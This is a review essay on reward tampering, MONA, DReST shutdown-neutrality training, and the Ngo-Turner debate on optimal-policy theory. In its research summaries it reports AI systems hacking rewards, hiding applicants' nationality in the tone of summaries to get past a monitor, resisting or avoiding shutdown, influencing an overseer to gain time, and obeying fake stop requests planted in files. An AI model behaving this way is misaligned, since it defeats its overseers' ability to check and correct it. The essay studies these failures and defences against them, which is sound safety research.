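An agent tampers with its reward when it interferes with whatever produces the reward, such as a sensor or a human rater. Early theoretical work on tampering used small causal diagrams, with arrows leading from the agent's action through later states to its rewards. In these diagrams, the agent has an incentive to control anything on a path from its action to a reward it is trained to maximise.

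Uesato, Kumar and colleagues proposed one remedy in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). Their agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other. Suppose the supervisor would honestly rate working at 1 and pressing a button at −1, but pressing the button adds 10 to any rating. If the supervisor rates the action the agent carries out, pressing the button earns 9 and working earns 1. With decoupling, an agent that presses the button half the time adds an average of 5 to both ratings. Working then gets 6 and pressing gets 4, so training favours working by the honest margin of 2.

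Uesato and colleagues proved that decoupled approval gives the right incentives when tampering affects the ratings of all actions equally. They also tested it on deep agents in simulated 3D environments.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, took the related idea of training on approval to language models. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, targets reward hacks that need at least two steps, where an early action sets up a later payoff. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces the early action because it credits each action with the rewards that follow. MONA trains each action only on the reward for that step:

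π(s) = argmax over a of [ rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a) ]

MONA trains an agent on the immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful each action will be later, made without seeing what actually happens. This judgement replaces the agent's own estimate of future reward in Q-learning's target, so the agent can learn a long plan only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues used a causal diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The proof is short because no path in the diagram leads from those states to the reward for the current action. The agent can still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action.

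The MONA paper proves that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the true optimal value of what follows. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do from that point, MONA performs at least as well as the expert. Both results follow from standard MDP theory.

Removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A one-step agent may set up a hack by accident if the first move gives a high immediate reward. A longer horizon doesn't always raise the agent's total reward either. In one small MDP, an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total reward of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

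### One-step approval on a board and in Gemini

The smallest experiment, Camera Dropbox, uses a four-by-four board. The agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees this. An agent that blocks the camera first can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. Farquhar and colleagues solved the task exactly with a table and varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. The MONA agent pushed in one box, while agents with a long enough horizon blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good performance without hacking.

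The original team also trained a neural network on the same board. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from the team's released data. After ordinary training, the network hacked the reward in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. After MONA, it hacked the reward in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

The two language-model experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each. In the first experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on tests it hadn't seen. In ten runs with each method, MONA produced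 lower measured reward and better code. Both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from whether the model got credit for the second step when learning the first.

In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

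After ordinary training, the model hardly ever triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without knowing the applicant's nationality. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. For example, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing the nationality on an application greatly reduced the ordinary model's performance but did not affect the MONA model's. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

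The monitor's penalty may have had little effect. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed its sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary model still hid the information. They think this was because the model tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment is good evidence that outcome rewards can produce hidden signals between steps, but weaker evidence that the penalty caused the hiding.

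Farquhar and colleagues designed these tasks so that a two-step hack was possible. They also tried an auction in which they expected two ordinary agents to learn to collude. The agents explored collusion but didn't settle on it, so the comparison with MONA was inconclusive. The experiments therefore show that MONA can prevent a hack that ordinary training finds, but not how often ordinary training finds one.

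### What one-step approval costs

MONA agents can't learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to appreciate. The paper's example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first took it for a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on current systems, where they think monitoring and fixing problems as they appear is enough. They intend it for systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

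MONA also does not prevent one-step hacks. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Developers have to make each step small enough for an overseer to judge, and nobody knows how small that is for a very capable agent.

MONA depends critically on how the overseer forms its approval. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the result obtained when a frozen copy of the model finished the task. The hack came back, because the model being trained learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy. Approval based on real outcomes restores the incentive that MONA was meant to remove.

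Heath tested simple classifiers, trained to recognise intended and hacked behaviour, as a less resource-intensive source of approval in Camera Dropbox. The best run had no reward hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. With longer training, the agent might have learned to do the task or to hack the reward.

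The theorem about incentives applies to both Gemini and a tabular learner because it concerns what the training objective rewards and requires no assumptions about the learner. It doesn't determine what a trained network will do, particularly a language model, whose behavior is also shaped by earlier training. The prediction that one-step training would prevent two-step hacks held in both language-model tasks, so more of this method than of AUP carried over to larger models.

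### Training an agent to be neutral about shutdown

The theorems about shutdown, including the power-seeking theorems, all assume that the agent has complete preferences, meaning that it can rank any two outcomes. The philosopher Elliott Thornley therefore proposes training agents that lack some of these rankings. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) calls the target condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST may prefer one ten-step trajectory to another, but has no preference between any ten-step trajectory and any twenty-step one.

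"Preference" here describes behaviour only. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Thornley and colleagues measure how well an agent's policy π satisfies POST with two scores:

Neutrality(π) = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

Usefulness(π) = Σ P(l) × E(coins | l) / max E(coins | l)

Neutrality is the entropy of P(l), the probability distribution over the agent's trajectory lengths. With two possible lengths, it is 0 if the agent always picks the same one and 1 if it picks each half the time. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen.

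In a simple example, an agent can reach a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press a button that delays shutdown long enough to reach a coin worth 4. An agent that always presses the button and takes the larger coin scores 1 for Usefulness and 0 for Neutrality. An agent that presses it half the time, and takes the best coin it can reach either way, scores 1 for both.

To train such agents, the researchers use Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same board many times in a row without being able to remember earlier rounds. In round i, a coin of value c earns

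λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length as in this round, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect at the chosen length. Dividing by m makes the best short trajectory worth as much as the best long one, and the first factor reduces the reward for repeating a length.

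Suppose there are two rounds and two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent always takes the best coin. It earns 1 in the first round. In the second, it earns 0.95 if it repeats the length and 1.05 if it switches. An agent that always presses the button collects 1.95 in total, while one that presses it half the time averages slightly over 2. Switching every time would earn 2.05, but the agent can't tell which round it is in, so it can't switch deliberately and its best policy is to choose at random.

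Thornley and colleagues proved that every policy maximising the DReST reward over more than one round has the highest possible Neutrality and Usefulness. Like the power-seeking theorems, this result is about optimal policies.

They then trained tabular agents on nine small boards using REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, because value-based methods such as Q-learning don't normally learn random policies. The proposal therefore suits the family of algorithms for which Orseau and Armstrong couldn't promise safe interruptibility. On the main example board, agents with an ordinary reward pressed the delay button almost every time, while DReST agents pressed it about half the time. Both kinds of agent collected nearly all the coins available at the episode lengths they chose.

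In a real task, nobody would know the exact value of m. To see how much this matters, the researchers left out the division and varied one coin's value from a hundredth of the other's to a hundred times the other's. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other.

### From one board to unseen boards and language models

A table trained on one board can't show whether an agent would behave the same way on another. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 boards and tested them on 200 others with new designs. They used A2C and PPO, two policy-gradient methods that also learn a value estimate. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the task with five multiple-choice answers. The test scores, averaged over five runs, were these:

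| Learner | Reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO network | ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO network | DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C network | ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C network | DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | ordinary | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DReST | 1.000 | 0.966 |

The DReST networks collected a larger share of the available coins than the ordinary networks on new boards, but a smaller share on the training boards. Cullen and colleagues suggest that acting at random helped to prevent overfitting. On a board with two lengths, a Neutrality of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one of them about 79% of the time. The language model came closer to an even choice, but its test prompts differed from its training prompts mainly in the values of the coins.

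An agent that chooses at random between lengths won't necessarily accept shutdown. In the real world, an agent can only change the probability of being shut down. Thornley argues that an agent that satisfies POST and other plausible conditions will never give anything up to change that probability. An agent that did would be like someone who decides to settle a choice by tossing a coin and then pays to bias the coin.

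Suppose an agent is equally likely to be shut down early or late, and will score 4 if shut down early and 10 if shut down late. It can raise the chance of a late shutdown to 90% by giving up one point in both cases. This raises its expected score from 7 to 8.4, so an ordinary expected-score maximiser would do it. The kind of agent Thornley wants would refuse, because its score would be lower whether shutdown came early or late.

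A later write-up of the experiments, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports a test of this step on two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers used DReST to train them on 2,048 prompts that involved no uncertainty about shutdown, then tested them on 500 prompts like the example above. Qwen's average probability of paying to delay shutdown was 0.62 before this training and 0.30 after it, while Llama's dropped from 0.42 to 0.23. Before training, delaying shutdown was each model's most likely answer on more than half of the prompts. Afterwards, it was the most likely answer on 0.6% of prompts for Qwen and none for Llama.

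Qwen went well past 0.5 and Llama moved further away from it, whereas more random answers would only have moved them towards it. But Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at every length, which the theory doesn't require. It may have learned a simpler rule of avoiding options that mention shutdown.

In an earlier test, Llama-3.2-3B could gain time by influencing a human overseer. DReST training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%. This is a large improvement, but 47% is still too high for a developer to rely on the training as a safeguard.

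The theorem about optimal policies holds for any learner that reaches the optimum, but a trained network may not reach it. The prediction that DReST would make agents neutral moved from tabular agents to deep networks and then to language models. The claim that neutral agents won't give anything up to avoid shutdown has only partial support, all of it from multiple-choice questions. None of the agents had to carry out a long task in which staying on would help.

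### Is neutrality worth its price?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the Usefulness score does not reflect a large loss of performance. On the board with coins worth 2 and 4, an ordinary agent collects 4 and a neutral one averages 3, yet both have a Usefulness of 1. If the larger coin is worth 100, the ordinary agent collects 100 and the neutral one averages 51. The gap grows without limit as the larger coin's value increases.

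Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax-dodger who reasons, "If I'm going to be jailed, I'd rather not have paid, and if I'm not, I'd also rather not have paid." The tax-dodger mistakenly treats going to jail as fixed, when paying affects it. A neutral agent likewise treats its shutdown time as fixed, although more time would often let it do more good.

Cullen and colleagues had acknowledged that their score differs from ordinary usefulness. They chose not to reward the total number of coins because the best policy would then be to delay shutdown every time. They also argue that real-world agents would behave like someone who is certain they can't change when they will die. Such a person can still work well at any task whose success doesn't depend on living longer. This answer is reasonable for most office work, but in giving it they concede Thorstad's point about tasks where staying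 on matters. They plan to measure the loss but haven't yet done so.

Thorstad also questions whether the problem is serious enough to justify the drawbacks of the solution. Thornley proved that, under six conditions, an agent will act to stop people from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button isn't pressed. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down changes the situation, because it is evidence that continuing may be dangerous and because the agent may also care about respecting the request. Thorstad gives the example of a pet dog, Thorstad's own, that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to.

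The theorem allows for an agent that learns from the request, since that agent may come to prefer shutdown. An agent that cares about the request for its own sake breaks one of the six conditions, that the agent be indifferent to whether it has tampered with the button. Thornley replies that POST is a backstop for agents whose values have turned out wrong, and such agents might not care about requests. Thornley also expects neutrality to be easier to train than good values, because the length of a trajectory is easy to observe and reward. Both sides of the argument depend on that comparison, which nobody has tested.

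Another worry is that a neutral agent might create other agents that aren't neutral. In a reply published with the later write-up, one of the researchers accepted that POST gives no guarantee against this. The researcher added that exact copies would also be neutral, and that a neutral agent wouldn't give up anything to hide what it was doing.

### What language models do when told to stop

*Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) measured shutdown resistance in 13 models by giving them a series of maths problems and warning them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. According to Thorstad's summary, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction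 took priority over all others, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%. Researchers at DeepMind later found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the prompt explained how to comply.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a wider range of work. They inserted requests to stop into recordings of agents at work and let the model under test respond. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from SWE-chat, a collection of developers' real sessions. In the main experiment, a model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. Across 63,000 trials, models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

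The researchers also ran the two benchmarks without the signature check. In a further test, they planted fake requests to stop in files and query results that the models read during a task, where the right response was to carry on. The first four columns of figures show how often each model failed to comply with a genuine request, and the last shows how often it obeyed a planted one:

| Model | SWE-bench, signature | SWE-bench, no signature | Terminal-Bench, signature | Terminal-Bench, no signature | Obeyed planted request |
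|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 11.0% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

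Qwen and Fable 5 ignored many genuine requests that they couldn't check, but they also ignored nearly all the fakes, so a high failure rate without a signature is partly a sign of caution. Missing authentication doesn't explain all the failures, since 60.8% of those on SWE-chat came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine.

No toy result predicted these rates. Some models do avoid shutdown, as the power-seeking theorems might suggest. But those theorems count goals in a fixed environment, so they can't explain why Qwen's rate was 13 times as high on Terminal-Bench as on SWE-bench, or why a signature check reduced it by three quarters. The safe interruptibility guarantee covers Q-learning agents that people override, whereas these models read a request and decide how to respond.

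A2C, which learned to disable the interruption on DeepMind's off-switch board, is the closest precedent for some language models' tendency to carry on with unfinished work when told to stop. But A2C learned this over many interrupted episodes, while the language models responded to a message in a single recording. Developers usually train all these models with policy-gradient methods, so a prediction based on A2C would have been much the same for Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Yet Grok 4.6 never failed to comply on SWE-bench, while DeepSeek V4 Pro failed in 16% of the trials without a signature.

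## Does theory about simple learners clarify or mislead?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected early on to theorems about optimal behaviour. Ngo thought they described the wrong thing and that studying them could make people worse at reasoning about real agents. Alex Turner, who was then developing the power-seeking theorems, disagreed.

### Ngo and Turner on optimal policies

The two debated this in an online discussion from around 2020. Ngo began with an example from evolution: the optimal human policy for reproductive fitness would require the best possible arrangement of neurons, and someone who had it would probably be born knowing an enormous amount. But nobody would use this fact to predict or change what people do.

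Turner answered that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy, so knowing what optimal policies look like is useful even if no agent reaches one. Anyone who thinks a training method is dangerous at the optimum but safe in practice should have a strong explanation. Turner also pointed out that the optimal case is easier to analyze mathematically than the nearly optimal one.

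Turner admitted that the convergence proofs cover tabular algorithms, which nobody uses for serious applications. Ngo replied that almost none of the non-trivial results hold under function approximation, so almost no interesting agent has been proven to become optimal. Engineers will always prefer an algorithm that works to one that merely has a convergence theorem. Ngo also disagreed that people have to understand the optimum first. Ngo knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the video game StarCraft, but could still say that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, was not going to take over the world.

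Turner compared the theorems to the physicist's spherical cow, arguing that it is better to start with a sphere and then work out which differences from real cows matter than to forbid anyone to think about spheres. Ngo replied that being simple doesn't make a model useful, and that some simple models leave the people who study them understanding less. Ngo's examples included behaviourism in psychology and recapitulation theory, the discredited idea that an embryo's development repeats the evolution of its ancestors.

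Ngo called an optimal table a "cheat sheet". It holds the right answer for every situation, while a skilled agent has to work answers out with limited time and memory. In a very small problem the two behave alike, so they are easy to confuse. Ngo compared this mistake to trying to learn how intelligence works by studying Blockhead, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that holds conversations by looking up stored replies.

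The four-entry table for the two-state example fits this description. A table for chess would have more entries than anyone could store, so a chess program has to approximate, and its mistakes depend on how it approximates. A theorem about the perfect table does not cover those mistakes.

Turner also defended theory on the grounds that it can refute bad proposals. Suppose someone claims that a superintelligent paperclip maker would keep people alive to trade with them. A critic can respond by describing a policy that yields more paperclips, such as taking the people's resources. If a human critic can think of this policy, so can a superintelligence. Similarly, nobody knows how the chess champion Garry Kasparov will open a game, but we can safely predict that he won't let a beginner checkmate him in two moves.

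This works well against claims about ideal agents. To use it against a claim about a trained agent, the critic also has to show that the agent could find the better policy and that it has the goal in question. Turner addressed the first requirement by separating policies that are easy to find from those that are hard to find. If the laws of physics gave godlike powers to anyone who performed some bizarre series of actions, doing so would be optimal for almost every goal, but it would be silly to expect a merely clever agent to do it. Avoiding shutdown is different, because people can already see that it helps with most goals. It is reasonable to infer that a clever agent could see this too, but that inference rests on what agents can work out, not on the theorem.

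Ngo's best point was that an agent shows instrumental convergence when it pursues the goals it has learned, which may be very different from a random sample of reward functions. If neural networks turned out to be good at learning rules of conduct but bad at learning to plan towards outcomes, training on almost any reward would produce agents that score well and don't seek power. Turner agreed that this mattered and narrowed the claim to say that the theorems help to show what a very capable agent won't do if its goal matches its training reward. But Turner remained highly sceptical that the idealised theory made anyone's reasoning worse.

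### What Turner later conceded

Turner later wrote in a note added to the discussion that Ngo was right about optimal policies, and that failing to listen was a serious error that made Turner's work much less useful. This is harsher than Turner's complaint about the 2021 paper, described earlier, because it also concerns what was lost by working on the wrong question.

In the note, Turner still finds the theorems interesting when applied to agents that plan using their own concepts and an internal utility function over outcomes described in those concepts. The argument then no longer depends on the training reward. If a robot's planner treats three rooms and shutdown as four separate outcomes and scores them arbitrarily, shutdown comes first in a quarter of the possible rankings, as before. If it treats all three rooms as "on", shutdown comes first in half of them. To apply the theorems to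 a network, researchers would therefore have to find a planner inside it and learn which outcomes it distinguishes.

Turner knows these theorems as well as anyone and had no incentive to disparage them, so the concession should be taken seriously. But it is narrow, because Ngo and Turner were arguing about inferring an agent's behaviour from what is optimal for a reward function, and much of the theory of reward hacking doesn't make that inference.

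### Skalse's case for theory

Joar Skalse, who worked on the definition of hackability and on the STARC distances, argues for that other kind of theory. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (Skalse, 2025) sets out a programme to determine mathematically when a reward function is good enough to optimise. This includes finding out whether methods of learning rewards from people ever arrive at a good one, and how badly they do when their assumptions about people are wrong.

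Skalse doubts that experiments alone can give acceptable assurance about very powerful AI, and wants numerical guarantees that rest on explicit assumptions others can audit. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour, shows why this is attractive. Any such method has to assume something about how people turn goals into choices. Suppose someone would rather have $10 today than $15 next week, but would rather have $15 in eleven weeks than $10 in ten. An algorithm that assumes people value money in proportion to its amount and discount it by a fixed factor each week can't explain both choices, because the first requires a factor below two thirds and the second requires one above it. It will therefore infer at least some of the person's goals incorrectly.

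Because the assumption is explicit, a critic can object to it and a mathematician can work out how much damage it does. Skalse, who has concentrated on this problem, says what would count as failure, which is rare in informal arguments about AI. If slightly wrong models of human behaviour can produce badly wrong reward functions, researchers should probably give up on inverse reinforcement learning.

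But an explicit assumption can still be impossible to check. The guarantees about reward hacking, for example, depend on quantities that a developer can't calculate without knowing the true reward. Such a theorem is useful because it identifies what a developer would need to know, but it doesn't provide the assurance that Skalse wants.

People sometimes ask Skalse whether reinforcement learning is outdated now that there are language models. Skalse replies that "reinforcement learning" refers to both a problem and a set of algorithms for solving it, and that the programme concerns the problem. Game theory similarly helps us understand conflicts between people who never calculate an equilibrium. This reply applies to the impossibility theorem about hackable rewards, but not to the safe interruptibility of Q-learning, which is a property of one algorithm.

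Skalse also argues that rewards will matter more as AI improves. A chess program that imitates strong players might become slightly better than any of them by combining their best moves, but to invent entirely new strategies it needs something like reward maximisation. In early 2025 Skalse expected the same to hold for language models once people wanted them to do things that humans don't already know how to do.

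Skalse acknowledges that the programme doesn't address inner alignment, the problem of whether a network's learned goals match the reward that trained it. This may be the bigger problem. A developer could have a provably good reward function and still end up with something like the CoinRun agent that ignored the coin. Ngo had a similar worry. A reader can accept both Ngo's criticism of the power-seeking theorems and Skalse's defence of reward theory, because we can know that a reward is worth optimising without knowing what an agent trained on it will want.

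### Matching the mathematics to the code

Someone who applies a theorem about MDPs to a real system has to decide what counts as a state, an action and a reward. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, shows how loosely researchers do this even for Atari games, which they have used as a standard test for over a decade. These are common practices in the software:

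| Part of the formal problem | What happens in practice |
|---|---|
| state | The agent sees a stack of four recent observations, which leave out some of the game's true state. |
| action | The software repeats each chosen action for four frames, and often removes joystick positions that have no separate effect. |
| reward | The software clips every reward to between −1 and 1. |
| starting state | The game begins with a random number of idle moves, often up to 30. |
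| transitions | Losing a life ends the episode by default in two popular software libraries and not in two others. |
| discounting | The agent learns from discounted rewards, but researchers report undiscounted totals. |

Castro concludes that the Atari benchmark is better described as a partially observable problem, in which the agent has to infer the state from what it sees. Several of these choices also strongly affect DQN's performance.

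Reward clipping is an example of what can go wrong. An agent that clips its rewards can't distinguish 1 point from 1,000, so, ignoring discounting, it would prefer three rewards of 1 to one of 1,000. The clipped reward is a proxy for the score, and the 2022 theorem implies that it is hackable in a game with rewards like these. Yet DQN clipped its rewards and still played arcade games at superhuman levels.

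The rule about losing a life matters because Orseau and Armstrong's guarantee doesn't cover interruptions that end an episode. A default setting in a software library could therefore determine whether the guarantee applies, and the engineer might never notice. Checking a safety theorem's assumptions requires reading the code as well as the proof.

Castro also collects evidence that tuning often matters more than an algorithm's mathematical properties. DQN improved significantly when researchers replaced its optimiser, the routine that adjusts the network's parameters. One new method appeared to beat Rainbow until another team tuned Rainbow properly. The ranking of DQN and Rainbow can also change with the choice of games. Comparing two deep agents, as Leike and colleagues did with A2C and Rainbow, may therefore be an unreliable way to test a safety theorem.

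Castro still keeps the formalism, but recommends that researchers state exactly how the mathematics corresponds to the code, and that they work more on understanding why agents behave as they do and less on raising their scores.

### How PPO lost its guarantee

PPO, one of the most popular deep reinforcement learning algorithms, descends from an algorithm with a proof that each update improves the policy, though not that the policy ever becomes optimal. The proof doesn't need a table, so it is a partial exception to Ngo's claim about function approximation.

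Kakade and Langford published the original algorithm, conservative policy iteration, in 2002. The learner looks for a candidate policy π′ that chooses better actions in the states its current policy π visits, and then moves a fraction α of the way towards it:

π_new = (1 − α) π + α π′

The danger is that the new policy will visit different states, where the candidate's choices may be worse. A small α reduces this danger faster than it reduces the benefit, as a simplified form of the bound makes clear:

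J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ αĀ / (1 − γ) − 2γεα² / (1 − γ)²

Here J is the expected return. The candidate's advantage in a state is how much better its actions are there than the current policy's. Ā is the average of this advantage over the states the current policy visits, and ε is its largest absolute value in any state. The benefit is proportional to α and the possible harm to α², so if Ā is positive, a small enough α guarantees an improvement.

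The guarantee requires very small updates. When γ is 0.99, the α that maximises this bound is at most about 0.0025, so an update moves the policy no more than about a quarter of one per cent of the way to the candidate. The learner also has to keep every policy it has mixed in, which is impractical when each is a large neural network.

In 2015, Schulman and co-workers extended the bound to policies that aren't mixtures, measuring the size of a change by the largest KL divergence in any state. This removed the need to store old policies, but the new bound still allowed only steps too small to be useful. Their practical algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), instead limits the average divergence over a sample of states, and the designer chooses the limit. An update within this limit can still make the policy worse, so TRPO lost the guarantee of improvement.

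PPO, introduced in 2017, also dropped the limit. It computes the ratio of each sampled action's probability after an update to its probability before, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. The ratio can still leave the range, because the probabilities of different actions depend on shared parameters. PPO keeps only the theory's advice to change the policy a little at a time, in a form that is simple to program and takes little compute.

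Turner could rightly cite this history as a case of an idealised result leading to something useful, and Ngo could rightly cite it as a case of engineers discarding the proof in favour of what worked. But the history is less encouraging for safety, because engineers dropped the guarantee. That did little harm with PPO, since anyone can check whether an agent's score is going up, but if a safety method loses its guarantee in the same way, there may be no score that reveals the problem.

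### Predicting which games deep agents can learn

Lower bounds hold for every algorithm, including deep ones, so they can seem like the safest part of theory to rely on. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* has similar negative results. It shows that the mismatch between low error and high regret, described earlier, can arise with realistic data, and that similar problems persist even when training keeps the policy close to a reference policy. This popular precaution can therefore fail, but the results don't show how often it does.

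Ordinary reinforcement learning can help show how far such worst cases are from typical ones. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) compared theoretical bounds with the performance of deep agents on 155 deterministic problems: 67 from Atari games, 55 from a set of procedurally generated games and 33 from gridworlds. They shortened some of the games to keep them manageable, and listed every state of every problem, tens of millions in some cases, to calculate the bounds exactly.

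Any algorithm provably needs about T × Aᵀ/2 steps of experience on some game with A actions and T moves. For the first 50 moves of the Atari game *Freeway*, with three actions, that formula gives more than 10²⁵ steps, yet PPO and DQN both solved it in under 1.5 million. The bound still applies to PPO and DQN, but it only means that each would need that many steps on some three-action, 50-move game, which need not be *Freeway*.

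Laidlaw and colleagues ran PPO for five million steps on each problem, and it found an optimal policy in 95 of the 155. They judged each bound by how well it ranked the solved problems by difficulty, how far it typically was from the number of steps PPO needed, and how well it predicted whether PPO would succeed at all:

| Basis of the bound | Rank correlation | Typical error | Success predicted correctly |
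|---|---|---|---|
| worst case | 0.24 | 72 billion-fold | 63% |
| time for random play to try everything | 0.35 | 6.3 million-fold | 72% |
| how far ahead rewards matter | 0.69 | 110,000-fold | 75% |
| deliberate exploration of new states | 0.26 | 20-fold | 67% |
| effective horizon | 0.81 | 31-fold | 86% |

The worst-case bound was almost useless for predicting whether PPO would succeed, since always guessing success would have been right 61% of the time. The bound based on deliberate exploration came close to the right number of steps but ranked the problems badly. It describes learners that seek out unfamiliar states, while PPO and DQN explore at random.

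The effective horizon, which did best, is the study's own measure and came from a surprising observation. In 104 of the 155 problems, an agent could act optimally by choosing, at each step, the action that would work out best if all its later moves were random. PPO solved 80 of those 104 problems, but only 15 of the other 51.

A game of ten moves with two options at each shows why this would make a problem easy. If every correct move earns a point, random play averages 5.5 points after a correct first move and 4.5 after a wrong one, so a few dozen random games are enough to tell them apart. If only one exact sequence of moves earns anything, random play after a correct first move succeeds once in 512 games, and the learner needs hundreds of games to notice any difference. The effective horizon combines the number of moves a learner has to search exhaustively with the number of random games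 it needs to judge each result. For *Freeway* it is at most 10.2, compared with 50 moves in the game, and the bound falls from 10²⁵ steps to about 180 million, which is still more than 100 times too high.

Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in the same problems they used to compare the bounds, and this overlap probably favoured their measure. They also tested the measure on changes to the problems, where it captured much of the effect of adding intermediate rewards to the gridworlds and of starting PPO from a policy trained on human play or on a similar game. Most of the older bounds can't predict any effect of extra rewards, because they don't depend on the reward function.

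This is the best evidence here that tabular calculations can predict what deep agents do. It also weakens one version of Ngo's argument. No proof guarantees that PPO or DQN will reach an optimal policy, but at least one of them did so in 119 of these 155 problems, so facts about optimal policies are sometimes relevant to trained networks. However, the games were deterministic and lasted only 10 to 200 moves.

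A more important limit for safety is that the study doesn't address generalisation. Laidlaw and colleagues chose deterministic problems partly to avoid it, since an agent can solve such a problem by learning a fixed sequence of actions. Their measure, the effective horizon, predicts how quickly an agent will master the game it is training on. It doesn't predict what the agent will do afterwards in situations it hasn't met, which was the subject of Ngo's objection.

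### When a network works like a table

Ngo's contrast between a cheat sheet and a skill may be less sharp than it sounds. *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies* (2026) proposes that one successful kind of robot controller, which learns to handle objects from a small number of demonstrations, essentially memorises a lookup table. On this hypothesis, the network finds the training image closest to the current camera image in its internal representation and retrieves the actions that went with it.

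If this is right, a dexterous robot can rely on stored actions, at least when it has little training data. But its most important difference from a tabular learner is that it has to determine which stored image is closest to what it sees. Two networks could store the same actions and behave differently in a new room because they measure similarity differently. These robots also learned from demonstrations instead of rewards, so they are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

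### What the two sides disagree about

Ngo and Turner disagreed partly about facts, namely whether capable networks will pursue goals by planning and which goals training tends to produce. The answers may depend on the algorithm. A network trained with PPO need not represent reward. Other agents learn a model of their environment and use it to evaluate possible futures, which makes them more like the agents in the theorems. If developers come to rely on such agents, Turner's original position will look more plausible.

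Some defenders of the power-seeking argument say that it is about very powerful agents, so the mild behaviour of today's models doesn't refute it. They may be right, but if today's models are too weak to count as evidence against the argument, their occasional resistance to shutdown can't count as evidence for it either. Defenders would need to specify what an agent must be able to do before the argument applies to it.

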